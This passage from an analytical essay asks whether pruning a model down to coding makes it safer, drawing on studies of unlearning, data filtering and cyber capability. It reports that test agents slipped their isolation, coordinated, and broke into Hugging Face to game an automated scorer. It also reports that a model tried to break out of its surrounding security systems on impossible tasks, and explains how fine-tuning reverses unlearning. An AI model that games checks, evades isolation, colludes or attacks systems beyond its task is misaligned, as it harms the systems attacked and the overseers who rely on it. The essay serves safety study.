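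This argument is mostly about limiting a system's tasks, whereas pruning limits its knowledge. Drexler includes limits on knowledge among the possible safeguards, but he also argues that a system can know a great deal and still do a bounded task safely. His example is translation, which may require knowledge of sports, technical subjects and human motives to be done well. A pruned coding model knows less, but anyone can still run it as an agent for days on an open-ended project.

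Pruning doesn't produce Drexler's separately testable components either. He argues that structure comes from combining components, not from dividing up a single system, and a pruned model is still a single system. Its smaller size may make it somewhat easier to inspect, but Jha's halved Qwen model still has 19 billion parameters, and its skills probably share many of them.

### Is the missing knowledge really gone?

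A model can fail every question on a subject and still contain the knowledge. The clearest evidence comes from unlearning, which usually means training a model to forget something. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, report that a few steps of fine-tuning can reverse the effects of current unlearning methods. This is true even of an idealized method that trains the model to imitate one that never saw the unwanted information. The two models then give similar answers on an exam, but the imitator still has the knowledge in its weights.

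Pruning might be more thorough because it deletes weights. In an early test, Pochinkov and Schoots (*Dissecting Language Models*, 2024) removed coding ability from general models as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill. They scored each neuron by dividing its average activation size on code by its average on general text, much like the ratio in Jha's domain-contrastive score. They then deleted the highest-scoring 2% of feed-forward neurons, recalculated the scores and repeated.

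In OPT-6.7B, an older dense model from Meta, accuracy at predicting the next token fell by about 35% on code when it fell by 5% on general text, and by about 80% when it fell by 20%. Jha deleted the parts that scored lowest, including ones that all text needs, while Pochinkov and Schoots deleted the parts that scored highest, which spares the shared ones. Removing one dangerous skill from a general model is therefore probably easier than removing everything except coding. But it requires a dataset that captures the skill, so it can't remove dangers that nobody has thought of.

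Pochinkov and Schoots expected pruning to erase skills more often than hide them. They didn't test this because retraining large models is expensive. One measure, the anamnesis index, is based on how much retraining it takes to restore the original performance. If a pruned model relearns a skill much faster than a model that never had it, some of the skill survived.

Some pruned models kept more ability than their scores suggested. Martin and colleagues' heavily pruned translation models, for example, regained most of their ability in a translation direction that the recovery training didn't cover. Knowledge can also be spread across many experts. DeepSeek-R1 still answered most medical exam questions after losing a random half of its experts, so its coding version may still hold some of the facts it seems to have lost, in experts that the router no longer selects at the right moment.

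### Removal that lasts

Keeping knowledge out of the training data seems to work much better than removing it later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They filtered the text in two stages:

1. A language model compiled a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Software flagged any training document that contained at least two of them.
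2. A small classifier read the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the training set.

The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and discarded every document the first stage flagged, between 8% and 9% of the total. The two-stage filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and filtering didn't measurably reduce their unrelated abilities. Earlier safeguards, added after training, failed within several hundred steps or fewer. By comparison, Dhoka and colleagues needed only a million tokens to restore most of the function-calling ability that pruning had removed from three small models. But function calling is a different kind of ability from knowledge of biology and may be easier to relearn.

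Relearning is still possible after filtering. The 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train each model, so a determined attacker with enough suitable text could train on more. O'Brien and colleagues also deliberately kept the models modest, training the unfiltered one only until it correctly answered half the questions on a public test of proxy knowledge, where guessing gets a quarter right. A stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remains.

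The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. None of the defences in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. This is a serious weakness for a coding agent, which often has a search tool and permission to read files.

Distillation can make the removal of knowledge last without filtering the original training data. Lee and colleagues trained a student model with random starting weights to imitate an unlearned model. The student acquired the wanted abilities but not the unwanted ones, presumably because it learned only from the unlearned model's outputs and never had the weights that still held the unwanted knowledge. Their method, UNDO, adds noise to a copy of the unlearned model, then trains the copy to imitate the version without noise. This also made unlearning harder to reverse on WMDP, the set of tests that includes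 the biology questions O'Brien and colleagues used.

This suggests that pruning is a poor way to erase knowledge. The surviving weights contain much of what the original model learned, which is why the pruned model needs little further training, but they may also contain knowledge that the developer wanted to remove. Recovery training can make this worse if the unpruned model is the teacher and the prompts cover more than code, because the teacher's answers may restore some of what the pruned model lost.

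For an open-weight model, even permanent removal would do little to prevent deliberate misuse, because someone who wants the biology missing from a pruned Qwen model can download the original. Removal can prevent misuse only if the developer keeps the full model private. Even when the original is public, removal could still reduce accidental harm from the pruned model.

### Is coding itself harmless?

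Coding ability overlaps with the ability to attack computer systems. A programmer looking for a security flaw has to understand unfamiliar code and find the mistake in it, and so does an attacker.

The two abilities have also advanced together. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported significant advances in "agentic coding and cybersecurity" in a model called Astra. Less than a month later, OpenAI designated it the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

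- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

Astra is a general model, so this doesn't show that a coding-only model could reach the same level. Jha's pruned models, which run on a home computer, are surely far below it. But domain pruning is meant to preserve the skills involved. Lasby and colleagues calibrated their largest models partly on records of bug fixing, which protects the experts that help a model find mistakes in other people's code. If pruning succeeds on a more capable model, the pruned model may still be dangerous in computing even if it is harmless in biology.

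According to OpenAI, such a model could cause severe harm if a malicious person used it for an attack or if it took harmful actions that nobody authorized. Restricting a model to code prevents neither. OpenAI's safeguards include limiting who can use the most advanced cyber abilities, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and monitoring its actions. People who download an open-weight model can run it without the access limits or the monitoring.

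Astra also seems to behave better than its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated tests with very hard or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI reported these figures itself and had every reason to present the new model favourably before a release. If they are roughly right, training improved the model's behaviour while its dangerous abilities grew. Narrowing a model could easily make it less safe if doing so also weakens its refusals.

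### Does a narrow model act less on its own?

An incident in July 2026 shows how much harm agents can do with computer skills. OpenAI was testing agents on problems that required them to exploit software flaws, and some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

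OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. These findings are somewhat uncertain because METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and it describes those agents as often unreliable.

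The incident involved general models, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes it primarily to an internal research prototype that the company didn't intend to release. But the attack didn't depend on knowledge of biology or history, so deleting that knowledge probably wouldn't have prevented it.

The agents needed more than the ability to write code. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some of those agents passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to that first agent. The agents also developed conventions for claiming and stopping work, and used a research paper to guess how the scorer would judge them. A model that couldn't plan or use ordinary language could hardly have done this.

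A model that had lost those skills would also be a poor programmer. To repair a real project, it has to understand a bug report in English, decide which files to change, and revise its plan when a test fails. Pruning can weaken some of the skills an agent needs. The version of DeepSeek-R1 pruned for coding, for example, was poor at operating a computer, but using operating-system tasks to choose which experts to keep prevented most of that loss. Anyone who wants a useful coding agent would make that change, and would lose whatever safety the weakness had provided.

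The incident also shows that giving an agent a bounded task isn't enough to make it safe. Drexler recalls the AI researcher Marvin Minsky remarking that even a narrow goal, such as playing the best possible chess, could lead a system to seek enormous resources. Drexler replies that such behaviour offers no benefit when a task is limited in scope and duration. Each agent in the test had a limited task, but when the task was impossible, attacking other systems could still seem a useful way to get a passing score.

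Drexler also argues that AI systems become less likely to collude as they grow more numerous and more varied. The agents in this incident were numerous, but many had the same aim, and their plan could succeed without all of them. The incident doesn't refute his argument, which is about systems that developers deliberately make different. But it does suggest that running thousands of copies of the same coding model carries a risk, however narrow the model is.

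### The best case for a narrow coding model

Narrowing a coding model may be worthwhile if it can no longer help with biological weapons, even if it could still be used to attack computers. Programmers rarely need detailed knowledge of viruses, and O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that a developer can leave much of it out of a model without harming other abilities. If the same is true of larger models, a company could offer a coding assistant that could give little help with making a pathogen, even if a jailbreak got past its refusals or someone stole its weights. An agent that misbehaved would also have fewer ways to do harm.

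The assistant would also be safer if it were bad at manipulating people, since an agent that can persuade people can get them to do things it can't do itself. But persuasion is probably much harder to remove than biology, because it depends on ordinary language and an understanding of what people want. A coding assistant needs both to follow requests and explain its work. A list of forbidden terms also wouldn't catch most of the relevant text.

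All of this depends on the removal lasting, and domain pruning alone gives little reason to expect that it will. A developer who wants a coding model without dangerous biology would do better to filter the training data, or to unlearn the biology and then distil the resulting model into a new one. Before claiming that the knowledge is gone, the developer should try to restore it by fine-tuning, and separately test what the model can do when given documents that supply the missing facts.
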